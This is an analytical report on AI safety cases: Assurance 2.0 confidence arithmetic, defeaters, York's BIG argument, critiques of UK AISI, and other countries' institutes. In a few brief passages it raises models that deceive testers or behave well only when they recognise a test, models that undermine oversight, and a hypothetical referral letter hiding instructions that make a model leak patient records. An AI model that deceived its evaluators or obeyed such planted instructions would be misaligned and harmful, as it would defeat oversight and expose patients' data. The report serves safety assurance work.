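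A more specific reason for caution about the shutdown defeater is that the panel differed most from the human forecasters on questions about politics and organisations, where the outcome depended on strategic decisions and recent events. Whether a company would withdraw a profitable model is such a question. Barrett and colleagues expected human experts to run such panels in the near term, perhaps with help from language models.

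The study did not use the panel's estimates in its calculation for the seven-day claim. It demonstrates a way to get probabilities and a way to combine them, but nobody has yet run the whole procedure from evidence to top claim on a real model.

### Which doubt to tackle first

Assurance 2.0 requires a developer to deal with every defeater, but a safety team with a release date has to start somewhere. Barrett and colleagues recommended beginning with defeaters that attack the logic, then those that would force the widest changes to the argument or the system. Early work on anything else might go to waste. For the remaining defeaters they proposed a score:

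Score = (probability that the defeater holds + gain in confidence from refuting it) / effort needed to settle it

The team can also weight each of the three quantities. Barrett and colleagues compared two defeaters, again with invented inputs. The first, that novel attacks have gone undetected for weeks, had a probability of 0.75 and an effort of 0.6. Refuting it would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 0.17 to 0.25, a gain of 0.08, so its score was (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38. The second, that managers under pressure ignore shutdown procedures, scored 0.85, so the team should look into detection first.

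Barrett and colleagues pointed out that the gains in confidence were about a tenth the size of the probabilities, so the weights would strongly affect the result. Adding the two is also questionable, because a defeater that is certain to hold but makes no difference to the top claim can still get a high score. Multiplying them would avoid this, although the team would still have to estimate both.

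Their advice on finding defeaters relies less on arithmetic. They accepted that a developer's team will argue for safety, much as a defence lawyer argues for a client, and wanted other people to argue the opposite. The team would first attack its own case, then colleagues who had not worked on it would do the same, followed by outsiders such as evaluation organisations or government agencies. This process is also a practical answer to Leveson's objection about confirmation bias. As an example, they cited an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One of the people involved attributed the finding partly to the reviewers having no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

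One doubt, that monitoring might miss a novel attack, raised a problem for Assurance 2.0 itself. Assessors have to estimate the risk before they can accept the doubt, but the template relied on monitoring precisely because nobody can describe novel attacks in advance. The assessors would therefore have to estimate the harm from an unknown attack. Barrett and colleagues suggested putting more emphasis on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from an attack, but did not work out an argument for it.

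### Five sub-claims at 95 per cent

A simpler, hypothetical example shows the uses and limits of such arithmetic. Suppose a top claim depends on five sub-claims all being true, and assessors are 95 per cent confident in each.

If the sub-claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77 per cent, but assessors will rarely know that they are independent. In the worst case, each sub-claim is false in a different 5 per cent of possible situations, so at least one is false in 25 per cent of them and the probability that all five are true is 75 per cent. In the best case, the sub-claims are all false in the same 5 per cent of situations, and the probability is 95 per cent. An assessor who doesn't know how the sub-claims are related can say only that the probability is between 75 and 95 per cent.

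With a range that wide, a board that wanted 90 per cent confidence could not tell whether it had reached that level. Testing each sub-claim more carefully on its own would not show how the sub-claims are related. Somebody would have to look for common causes, such as a single flawed dataset behind several test results.

If the writer forgot a sixth sub-claim that is only 50 per cent likely to be true, the probability that all six are true is at most 50 per cent and could be as low as 25. Neither the 77 per cent figure nor the range from 75 to 95 reflects this risk, because both cover only the listed sub-claims.

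Assurance 2.0 allows for this doubt with a side-claim that the list is complete. An assessor can give that side-claim a probability and include it in the calculation. But this means estimating how likely it is that everyone has overlooked something, and more tests of the five known claims will not improve that estimate. In an example Barrett and colleagues gave from their own work, their expanded argument considered only financial losses, so it could have scored 95 per cent and still left out deaths.

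### The originators revise their method

Bloomfield and Rushby never put much trust in the absolute figures, which they had recommended mainly for less critical systems and for comparing versions of an argument. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), they stopped recommending the product and the sum of doubts for general use. They wrote that both methods give very low confidence in the top claim and take almost no account of the argument itself.

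The new method depends on why the writer divided the claim. Sometimes two sub-claims support the same conclusion by different routes, as when programmers both test software and analyse its code to show that it contains no unreachable sections. The second route should then increase confidence. If testing gives 95 per cent confidence and analysis 90 per cent, and the two are independent, the assessor multiplies the doubts of 5 and 10 per cent to get 0.5 per cent, which leaves 99.5 per cent confidence in the conclusion. If the assessor is only 90 per cent sure that the two routes are different enough, confidence falls to about 89.5 per cent, which is lower than from testing alone.

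In other arguments, each sub-claim covers a separate part of the problem, such as a different hazard. The assessor averages the confidence in each sub-claim, weighted by that part's share of the risk. For example, if the assessor is 90 per cent confident about a hazard that accounts for 60 per cent of the risk, 95 per cent confident about one that accounts for 30 per cent, and 80 per cent confident about the remaining 10 per cent, the average is 90.5 per cent.

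An average can hide one very weak sub-claim among many good ones. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors must first check that the argument is sound, and would reject the weak sub-claim at that point. This defence relies on the assessors to catch the weak sub-claim, because the formula can miss it.

The new method does not help with the seven-day claim. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss that example and conclude that the old product is "exactly the right method" where the steps accumulate as they do there. A developer could still raise confidence in one of the steps by finding a second, different way to detect attacks. Barrett and colleagues had suggested something similar, such as combining intelligence from companies' security centres with automated monitoring of criminals' chat groups. The developer would still have to detect the attack, revise the case and shut down in time.

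### A number or a reasoned judgement

Supporters of expressing confidence as a number want decision-makers to be able to compare it with an agreed limit. Words are easy to misread, and Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of officials who interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways before the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. A developer with limited time can also use numbers to see where a little more evidence would help most.

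The best argument for quantifying confidence comes from a formula in the same report by Bloomfield and Rushby:

Overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is not)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety case gives the yearly probability of a catastrophe as 10<sup>-7</sup>, the limit in the outline by Buhl and colleagues. P, the assessors' confidence in the argument, is 95 per cent, and if the argument is wrong the yearly probability is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in 20,000, or 500 times the limit. Nearly all of it comes from the 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong, so a developer that reports the 10<sup>-7</sup> without its confidence in the argument leaves out the most important figure.

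The same calculation also supports the other side. The assessors would need 99.99 per cent confidence in the entire safety case to reduce the overall risk to even twice the limit, but Barrett and colleagues could not see how to justify 99.3 per cent confidence in a single part of a small fragment.

Sceptics add that a precise figure can displace better judgement. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers were seriously worried about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Barrett and colleagues, and Bloomfield and Rushby, discuss a technical critique by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 methods of quantifying confidence and showed that several could produce implausible results. In one method, cutting confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9 per cent to 0.01 per cent lowered confidence that the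 system was safe only from about 90 to 86 per cent.

Many practitioners share these doubts. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 of them. By Barrett and colleagues' count, 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively, one viewed them positively, and five were undecided or unclear. The sample is small, but these are the specialists who would have to produce the confidence figures.

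The alternative is a written judgement that records any doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a "sentencing statement", in which an evaluator explains why the evidence is sufficient, which doubts they explored and what evidence could prove them wrong. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, including the reasons for raising it, the assumptions behind it and how much damage it could do. The reasons are especially important when someone dismisses a defeater, because they let a later reviewer check whether the dismissal still makes sense. The paper also warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence to create an illusion of rigour.

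With a written judgement, two evaluators can read the same record and reach opposite decisions, and neither the developer nor the public can tell in advance how many doubts are too many. Some assurance specialists count the resolved doubts, writing "7|8" for seven out of eight, but this does not fix the problem because the remaining doubt could be trivial or serious enough to defeat the case.

UK AISI has been cautious about putting numbers on confidence. It did not expect high confidence from its 2024 sketches, and the cyber template set no numerical limit. In February 2025, Hilton and his co-authors still listed quantifying confidence as an unsolved problem.

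On the present evidence, the sceptics are right about release decisions. The result of such a calculation depends heavily on guesses and on how the writer divided the claims, so a developer should not release a model because the result is above 95 per cent. The calculation is more useful for comparing two versions of an argument, or for finding the step on which the whole argument depends. Bloomfield and Rushby largely agree, since they treat logic and the search for defeaters as the main tests and probability as a supplement.

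Barrett and colleagues would still show executives a number, on a chart that also rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the extent of scientific agreement. In their mock-up for the cyber case, the other three ratings can be high while the number is low. They expected executives who saw this to start asking questions.

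## Criticism from York and other safety engineers, and the institute's replies

A confidence figure covers only the argument as written, and safety engineers at the University of York think UK AISI and its partners have left most of the argument out. In their view, a safety case should start from a system used in a particular setting and follow it from design to retirement. The institute's first template starts instead from what a model can do shortly before release.

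### Contact between York and UK AISI

York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy opened in April 2024 and works on shipping, transport and health care, among other fields. In *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation puts its grant to the centre and its predecessor at £13.9 million between 2017 and 2028.

The centre's director, John McDermid, has advised the government on frontier AI. He reviewed the paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier models that the institute's parent ministry published in 2023, and gave evidence to a House of Lords committee. He is also one of about a hundred named contributors to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, but none of these roles shows that he worked with UK AISI.

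The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's news page up to May 2025 lists work with NHS Digital, the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the National Railway Museum, but does not mention UK AISI. Irving also did not include York among the partners he named in 2024, though he was talking to unnamed system safety researchers who could have included someone from York.

York also did not win one of the institute's grants for research on AI in wider society. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists all 20 winners, chosen from more than 300 applications, but does not show whether York applied. York's money for frontier AI came from another public funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to the University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025), the £460,000 grant pays for a simulation study of how frontier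 models could safely drive cars.

Each side cites the other's work. In their 2025 post on how to use safety cases, Buhl and colleagues cited the cross-industry review that Ibrahim Habli co-wrote, and the York engineers have quoted UK AISI with approval. On the scale of contact, this is one-sided reuse in both directions. Neither side has published evidence of a joint post, grant, event, review or paper, so York appears to have made its criticisms without working with the institute.

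### The BIG argument

Habli and McDermid (2024) wrote about the expanding range of harms from AI in *AI Safety*, for the Safety-Critical Systems Club. In March 2025, they and five colleagues at the centre proposed a way to cover these harms in one safety case, in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). They call capability testing "upstream" safety because it happens before anyone has settled on a use for the model. "Downstream" safety concerns a particular system doing a particular job. They describe the upstream work as essential but see major gaps between it and the harm that people could suffer from products built on these models.

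BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument has an ethical part at the top, which rests on a part about the whole system in its setting. Below that are parts about the AI models inside the system, whether general-purpose or built for one job. UK AISI's capability tests would supply evidence for a part at the bottom. The institute's template instead has a broad, undeveloped claim of safety at the top and a detailed argument about the model underneath.

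A hospital example shows why the setting matters. Researchers had trained a model to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the drugs raises blood pressure, and a sudden change of dose can seriously harm the patient. The team compared the model's recommendations with what clinicians had done in the same 2,160 cases. Clinicians made large changes between consecutive doses in 3 per cent of cases, while the model recommended such changes in 35 per cent.

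The team then retrained the model with the relative change in dose as an input and a penalty for changes above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which grew with the excess. The retrained model recommended large changes in 8 per cent of cases, still more than twice the clinicians' rate. The team could find and reduce the problem only because somebody knew what a sudden change of dose does to a patient, and a general test of medical knowledge might never have revealed it.

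Habli and colleagues also want analysts to study how people work in practice. In intensive care, the standard procedure requires a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug by infusion. In an emergency, a doctor may tell the nurse to start the infusion, with the prescription to be written later. Software that required an electronic prescription first would enforce the official procedure but could delay urgent treatment. Testing the model alone would not reveal this fault, because it lies in the mismatch between the software and how the ward works.

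The ethical part covers who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. A developer would have to show that no group bears the risk without any of the benefit, and justify any trade-off between safety and values such as privacy or a patient's control over treatment. This is a change from the cyber template, which left others to weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

The proposal is least developed for general-purpose models. Seven of its eight worked examples deal with narrower problems, such as a robot that helps people dress, a satellite that detects wildfires, and image classifiers. The eighth is a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the British and American institutes, in which jailbreaks got the model to help with harmful requests. For this part of the argument, Habli and colleagues redrew Clymer's four argument types in GSN and required the writer to define terms such as "unacceptable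 outcomes", but they did not work out how a hospital would use the result.

They also conceded that some capabilities are worrying in any setting, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining human oversight. They argued that developers should show with high confidence that a model does not behave in these ways, then assess the risk of each use as soon as they know what it will be. A safety institute could accept these points and continue most of its present work.

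### The charges of 2026

Feakins and colleagues, including Habli, were much more critical a year later. Clymer's paper and GovAI's had both recommended safety cases partly because older industries use them. Feakins and colleagues point out that this reason holds only if AI researchers adopt the methods as well as the name. Researchers who adopt only the name are presenting evidence at release and should call it that.

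The safety engineers' main criticism is that AI researchers tend to argue a model is safe because testers found nothing unacceptable when it was ready for release. Such an argument can leave out whether the developer removed material about weapons from the training data, or whether managers considered the danger of a design whose reasoning nobody can read. The critics argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, with tests, such as those for bird strikes, as one step among many.

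This criticism is fair to the cyber template but less fair to UK AISI's plans as a whole. In 2024 AISI defined a safety case as an argument about a "particular training or deployment context", and its 2025 post described a case that evolves throughout development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the later work mentions development but find little detail there.

They also object to Hilton and colleagues' proposal to write a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, which they think would split up a process whose stages affect one another. The objection is weak, because Britain's nuclear inspectors also expect a valid safety case at each stage of a plant's life. Separate cases do no harm if each takes account of earlier decisions.

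The criticism about organisations is stronger. Feakins and colleagues read Hilton's paper as implying that arguments about a company's culture and training matter only for less capable systems. They suspect instead that a system's safety depends more on the people around it as the system becomes more capable and opaque. OpenAI's accident of September 2026 supports their view, because better capability tests would not have corrected the badly configured DNS service.

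Some other criticisms concern how AI researchers use the older literature. In the cyber template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. Adelard lets authors omit the argument where the link is obvious, but here it is far from obvious. Barrett and colleagues had already supplied some of the missing steps in 2025 by dividing the company's promise into detection, revision and shutdown.

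Feakins and colleagues also criticise Clymer's proposal for a "risk case" to accompany each safety case. They say that the Ministry of Defence and others have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. Haddon-Cave did propose them as a replacement, but Clymer did not, and his version relied on outside authors, so the ministry's decision is weak evidence about whether it would work.

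They are also uneasy when AI researchers write about a "national security safety case", because engineers have usually kept safety and security separate. But Habli had argued in the BIG paper the year before that frontier models' hacking abilities call for closer integration of the two. That earlier position seems better suited to a model that can both make mistakes and carry out attacks.

Feakins and colleagues also disagree with Clymer's suggestion that regulators could eventually turn good safety arguments into hard standards. They argue that a safety case has to change with the system and its setting, and that rigid rules defeat its purpose. They do want industry standards for frontier AI, similar to those for cars, but as support for safety cases.

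Feakins and colleagues list 13 examples of the work they criticise, from UK AISI, GovAI, AI companies and others, and say that none of it had been through formal peer review. They put this down to how fast the field moves. They published their own paper in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI.

Feakins and colleagues blame this literature for some of the confusion among AI researchers. Bowen and colleagues had written that evaluators can stop testing once they have confirmed a single compelling safety case. Safety engineers would not accept that, since military equipment stays under review until it is scrapped. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk all through development.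 This is good practice, but the Nimrod inquiry found that even an established industry could fall well short of it.

Their own example starts from the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two dangers: a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and a model that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the developer needs evidence from development, release and the period afterwards.

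For weapons, the developer first accepts that it cannot remove all the relevant information from the training data. It then trains the model on human ratings to discourage harmful answers, and trains it to reason about safety rules before replying. Some risk remains, and training on human ratings may also make the model more likely to flatter its users. A named "risk owner" must accept these risks or pay for further work, so somebody is answerable for the decision, which was not the case in the cyber template.

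The example is only a basic outline that leaves others to fill in the goals and evidence. Its walkthrough also does not link either danger to a particular use. It shows how to follow a model through its life, but it starts from the same catastrophes as the work it criticises.

### Khlaaf on thresholds

Heidy Khlaaf comes from safety-critical engineering and works at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. She is more worried about who sets the standard of safety. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) trace today's risk thresholds to the first risk analyses of the Cold War, such as those for nuclear systems. Defence and other safety-critical systems still have to meet such thresholds, but governments have not agreed on equivalents for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West want people to decide democratically how much harm to human life is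 acceptable. They fear that AI will instead get weaker thresholds, and they blame the focus on existential risk for helping to push established ones aside.

A related objection applies to capability tests, even good ones. A score is meaningful for safety only when somebody states what the model will do, whom it could hurt and how often that would be tolerable. A hazard analysis of a defined use has to answer those questions. The cyber template could leave "unacceptable" undefined because it did not consider a specific case, such as a particular waterworks and the number of customers it serves.

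Existential risk is also hard to assess with the usual method, in which engineers combine the probability of a harm with its severity. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity looks infinite and so does the risk. They turn to the British rule that an operator must reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, and may stop when the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. No cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so a developer following this rule could never stop reducing the risk. Someone still has to choose a finite limit, as GovAI did with its one catastrophe in ten million years, and it is unclear who has the authority to do so.

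### One model in a hospital and on the open internet

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model to a hospital, which uses it to draft letters for patients to take home. The same model answers questions from the public through an app. The details and numbers here are invented.

The hospital sends out 200 letters a day, or 73,000 a year, and one draft in a thousand gives a wrong dose. Doctors check every draft and catch nine errors in ten, so about 7 wrong doses a year reach patients. After some months the doctors trust the model more and check less carefully. They now catch six errors in ten, so 29 wrong doses a year reach patients, four times as many as before, even though the model has not changed.

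An analyst following the BIG argument would write a safety case that covers how doctors check drafts when they are tired, whether the hospital measures the errors they miss, and whether patients who read little English face more of the risk. A team following the cyber template would instead compare the model with an apprentice hacker, and its results would not change when the doctors began checking less carefully.

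| Problem | Safety case for the hospital | Safety case for the model |
|---|---|---|
| A letter gives the wrong dose | Likely to find it | Outside its scope |
| Doctors stop checking properly | Likely to find it, if someone watches them work | Outside its scope |
| A member of the public gets help with a cyber attack | Outside its scope | Likely to find it |
| The model behaves well only when it recognises a test | Likely to miss it | Looks for it, but could miss it |
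| A referral letter hides instructions that make the model send patient records to a stranger | Finds it only if the analysts consider attackers | Finds it only if the testers give the model a hospital's tools |

Both the hospital's analysts and the model's testers could miss the last problem. Habli and colleagues say that safety work has historically concentrated on accidents, so the analysts may assume that a referral letter is harmless. The testers do think about attackers, but they may have tested the model without giving it access to patient records, and the risk exists only once somebody has connected the model to the hospital's systems.

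A definition of catastrophe can also exclude harm that is spread across many events. If 300 hospitals used the model in the same way, about 8,800 wrong doses a year would reach patients, but no single event would count as a catastrophe under the definition in Clymer's 2024 paper. Feakins and colleagues similarly ask whether the fault in a model that has learned the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars.

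The hospital's approach has the opposite weakness. Its analysts could show that the letters are safe, and thousands of schools, banks and law firms could do the same for their own uses, but anyone with the app could still ask it for help with an attack. The app has no ward to observe and no fixed list of tasks. If an analyst defined its setting as "the public asking anything", the hazard analysis would have to cover almost everything people do.

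The obvious answer is for the company to write a case for the model and the hospital to write one for the letters that rely on it. The BIG argument allows this, since several system arguments can rest on arguments about the models they use. The company would have to share its evidence and warn the hospital before changing the model. It may not want to share the evidence, and the hospital may have nobody who can judge it.

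### The institute's position

UK AISI does not appear to have answered York or Khlaaf directly. Its position has to be inferred from papers and posts, most of which predate the criticism.

The most likely reply is that a general-purpose model has no single setting. Buhl and colleagues at GovAI wrote in 2024 that the open-ended uses of frontier models make their harms hard to predict. Irving suggested in his post that developers could tailor safety cases to their own technical and deployment contexts, so the people who know a setting would work out its details. He also mentioned design domains, which state the conditions an autonomous system is built for, as one way to add structure.

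A second inferred reply is that some severe harms are not specific to one use of a model. A model that can hack is dangerous wherever an attacker can reach it, and a model that deceives its testers undermines the evidence for every product built on it. York's engineers largely agree, and Habli and colleagues compare such capabilities to a common cause failure, in which one fault defeats several protections at once. It makes sense to look for such a fault once, in the model, before thousands of customers depend on it.

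The institute could also reply that it has a different job. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government told it to focus on the most advanced capabilities, and argued that only governments can run national security tests because these require very sensitive knowledge. A hospital, for example, cannot test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. This is a good reason for UK AISI to run such tests, but they are still not a complete safety case.

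UK AISI has never claimed that they do. Irving wanted evidence about the deployment context, the potential harms and the company's organisation, as well as test results. A later UK AISI report, which Habli and colleagues quote with approval, said that safety cases should cover more than "just the technical system". The dispute is therefore mostly about what the institute has published so far. None of the five publications it had listed by the end of 2025 was a safety case for a model in a hospital, factory or comparable workplace.

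UK AISI has funded outside research on the places where AI is used. In the UK government's announcement of the grants programme, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, Christopher Summerfield, a research director at the institute, called it a major step towards deploying AI safely into society. One of the 20 grants went to the company Newton's Tree for a project on the use and oversight of language models in clinics. Another went to the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and a partner, for a project on AI in high-hazard environments. This second grant is the closest UK AISI's funding has come to the older safety profession. Neither project's title mentions safety cases, though, and the programme ran alongside the institute's testing of models.

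### Changes on each side

York's engineers have adjusted their position. The BIG argument gave capability tests a separate place, and the 2026 paper began its example with catastrophe, deception and weapons. The engineers still demand that somebody link these to decisions made throughout a system's life.

The institute's clearest change was to borrow hazard analysis from older industries in its research agenda of May 2025. Feakins and colleagues do not cite the agenda, so they missed the best counterexample to their claim that the institute's work diverges from safety engineering. The agenda came out two months after the BIG paper, but nothing in it connects the change to York. The institute also applied hazard analysis to loss of control, and left the use of models in places such as hospitals to others.

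OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training six months after Feakins and colleagues complained that such cases arrive too late, though the accident that September had given it a more pressing reason to publish them.

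## Institutes in France, Japan, Singapore, Australia and the United States

UK AISI recruited mainly AI researchers, who then borrowed from safety engineering. Other governments involved existing laboratories, research agencies and standards bodies in their new institutes. This brings in people who have spent years checking products, but they may never work on a frontier model or write a safety case.

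### France's testing laboratory

France opened its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025 by bringing together four existing bodies: the national testing and measurement laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, the government's office of experts on digital regulation.

Ten days after the opening, LNE (2025) reported that it had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. It built up this record before INESIA existed. INESIA's three tasks are to evaluate the reliability and performance of AI models, secure advanced models, and support regulation. LNE did not say which of these it would work on, or name a test it had run for the institute.

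The four bodies worked together on ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l’IA* (2025), an analysis of the cyber risks of AI systems in general. The data protection authority CNIL and the defence ministry's AI agency AMIAD also contributed, and 19 countries co-signed it. ANSSI and its partners then based a crisis exercise on the analysis. According to ANSSI (2025), the exercise aimed to spread good practice in responding to a cyber attack on an AI system, and to get AI and cybersecurity professionals talking to each other. A risk analysis is one part of a safety case. However, ANSSI led this one, and the list of contributors does not show what LNE added.

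### The American consortium

The United States recruited far more widely. In November 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, announced a consortium to support its new AI safety institute. The first list of members, published by NIST (2024), includes several organisations from safety engineering:

- UL Research Institutes, whose sister organisation publishes the self-driving car standard UL 4600
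- Exponent, a consultancy that investigates engineering failures
- the National Institute for Aviation Research at Wichita State University
- the standards bodies BSI and IEEE
- the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, whose field is how people work with machines

SRI International, where John Rushby works, also joined, as did METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and GovAI. Organisations from both professions were therefore in the same consortium nine months before UK AISI's conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. But the members are organisations, so the list does not show whether Rushby or any other assurance specialist took part.

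The consortium had more than 290 members by December 2024, when they met in person for the first time. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, they presented a template for companies to report how they manage the risks of generative AI, findings on how to test whether models help with chemical or biological misuse, and an assessment of safeguards. NIST did not credit any of this to a particular member or call any of it a safety case. UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety Research Institute Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium* stresses independent assessment but does not name anything UL would produce.

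In 2025 NIST renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that CAISI is still the federal body that evaluates frontier models. Its priorities have changed, however, and the focus areas NIST (2026) listed in March include spreading American AI at home and abroad, tracking competition with China, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

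The consortium kept "AI Safety Institute" in its name for another year, until May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and gave it six task groups on measurement, innovation and adoption. NIST had to restart the group on chemical and biological security, and expected the consortium's work to "resume in earnest" only in August.

One of the six groups is drafting a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It will offer tools for deciding whether an AI system meets its design requirements and whether it is good enough for its intended use. Engineers have long asked both questions about trains and aircraft. The first is harder to answer for a frontier model because there are few design documents to check it against. The second requires a defined use, which York's engineers say capability tests lack.

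Most of the safety engineering members stayed. NIST's list, updated on 20 October 2026, still includes UL, Exponent, the Wichita institute, BSI, IEEE and SRI, but not the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. It also includes Boeing, Lockheed Martin, RTX, GE Aerospace's research arm and the testing company Intertek, none of which was on the first list.

The public will find it hard to learn what any of these members contribute. Under the new agreement, described in NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, a member may describe its role publicly only in a paragraph that NIST has written, and must clear anything longer, such as an opinion article, with the agency. The agreement must also name every participant, so NIST knows which engineers are involved. The public evidence supports no more than a joint meeting on the scale of contact.

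### Robots in Japan

Japan's institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body. Twelve ministries and agencies and five public organisations oversee or support it, according to an overview by Japan AISI (2025). They include the ministries for transport, health and defence, and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a large research agency.

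Japan AISI's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (2025) lists three areas of work for AIST in the partnership: guidelines and standards, evaluation methods that apply to any kind of AI, and methods for particular fields. Safety engineers' role is most visible in robotics, one of these fields.

Yoshihiro Nakabo of AIST leads Japan AISI's robotics group. He has worked on the safety of care, service and factory robots since 2005, and chairs working groups on international standards for robots and small electric vehicles. *Implementation of AI Safety Evaluation in the Robotics Field* (Japan AISI, 2026) lists the group's members, including Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Hitachi, Panasonic, Mitsubishi Electric and the Japan Quality Assurance Organization, a certification body. The group meets jointly with a robot industry association's AI safety group.

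Robot engineers like Nakabo traditionally worry about physical harm, such as a collision or an electric shock. They rely partly on functional safety, which means making sure that a protective function works when it is needed. For example, a scanner must stop a robot when a person steps too close. A robot that can talk can also frighten people, which Nakabo's group calls a psychological risk, or discriminate and spread false information, which it calls a social risk. A scanner cannot prevent either, so the group wants additional design guidelines.

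It chose two uses to study. In the first, a robot takes orders and delivers drinks at a centre that Kawasaki runs. The group gives two examples of what could go wrong:

- A child asks what the robot recommends, and the robot suggests alcohol.
- A guest asks for 100 cups, and the robot agrees to bring them.

The proposed remedy is guardrails, controls that check or block what the robot says and does. The evaluation would test whether the robot can recognise from images that a guest is a child. For a safety case, somebody would have to decide how often the robot may mistake a 15-year-old for an adult, and what it should do when its camera cannot see the guest. The order for 100 cups is a different kind of problem, because a foolish answer from a language model could lead the robot to carry a heavy load through a crowded room. The robot's makers would have to connect their argument about the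 model to their argument about the machine.

In the second use, people remotely operate ten small vehicles, indoors and outdoors, with help from AI. The group plans to use field tests and the system's logs to study how well the operators keep watch and where their responsibility ends and the AI system's begins. A person watching ten vehicles that nearly always work properly may become less attentive, as the hospital doctors did when checking letters, and not react in time when one goes wrong.

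The group had not settled who among manufacturers, service providers and users manages AI safety, or how much risk people should tolerate. It wrote on one slide that humans can take responsibility but AI cannot. York's engineers would probably approve of these questions because they concern particular machines doing particular jobs.

The café trials had not yet taken place in January 2026. Four months later, *JAI-Trust ロボティクス分野の取り組み* (Nakabo, 2026) listed new members, including Seiko Epson, and plans for further demonstrations and published guides. The slides associate the institute with guidelines and certification, which would give it a more formal role in approving products than UK AISI has. Neither presentation includes trial results or a safety case.

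Nakabo works for AIST rather than the institute, but he is a robot safety engineer who runs one of the institute's groups and chooses its problems together with manufacturers and a certifier. This is stronger evidence of influence than an acknowledgement in a paper. However, his group studies finished products, though some will contain general-purpose models. It is also part of a working group that, judging by the title of Japan AISI's *Business Demonstration Project to Promote AI Utilization through AI Safety Evaluation* (2025), aims partly to get more people using AI. A group with that aim has some reason to find that a robot is safe, and critics of safety cases worry about this kind of pressure.

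Akiko Murakami of the institute and ten researchers at the University of Tokyo also wrote a survey of ways to control physical risk in robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build products. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues) reviews methods for robots in general and does not have to show that any one robot is safe enough to use.

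Some of AIST's work on AI has no documented link to the institute. In May 2026 AIST and four partners announced results that included a practical guide to generative AI and safety evaluation methods for health care and daily life. PR Times' *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026) does not list the institute as one of the five. One partner, the Japanese company Citadel AI, is also a member of the American consortium.

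### Singapore's tests of finished products

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the largest exercise in testing AI products, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in February 2025. The Singapore AI Safety Institute did not run the pilot, although IMDA is also the government agency in charge of the institute. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University leads the institute's technical work. Singapore AISI's *About Us* describes tests of AI agents and of models in several languages, done with institutes in Japan, Canada and South Korea, but does not mention the pilot. MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, which announced the pilot, lists the institute's joint testing with Japan as a separate project.

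The AI Verify Foundation thought that most AI testing dealt with models, whereas a hospital or bank needs to know whether its whole application is reliable. It therefore paired companies that used AI products with outside testing firms. Under the rules set out in its *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to contain at least one large language or multimodal model and be live or intended to go live. The outside firm had to test the application itself, not only the model inside it.

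Seventeen companies and 16 testing firms took part, about half from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including Britain and the United States. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, though seven of those were trial versions or open to only a limited group. Twelve served people inside an organisation and five served customers or the public. In 12 of the 17, a person was part of the process, for example by checking the AI's output.

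Deciding what to test was hard. Most companies cared about accuracy and robustness, the rules of their industry, and harmful content. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in products for the public. Testers usually needed new test data for each use, and many added red-teaming or simulations of unusual cases. This agrees with York's complaint that general capability tests leave out much of what matters in a hospital.

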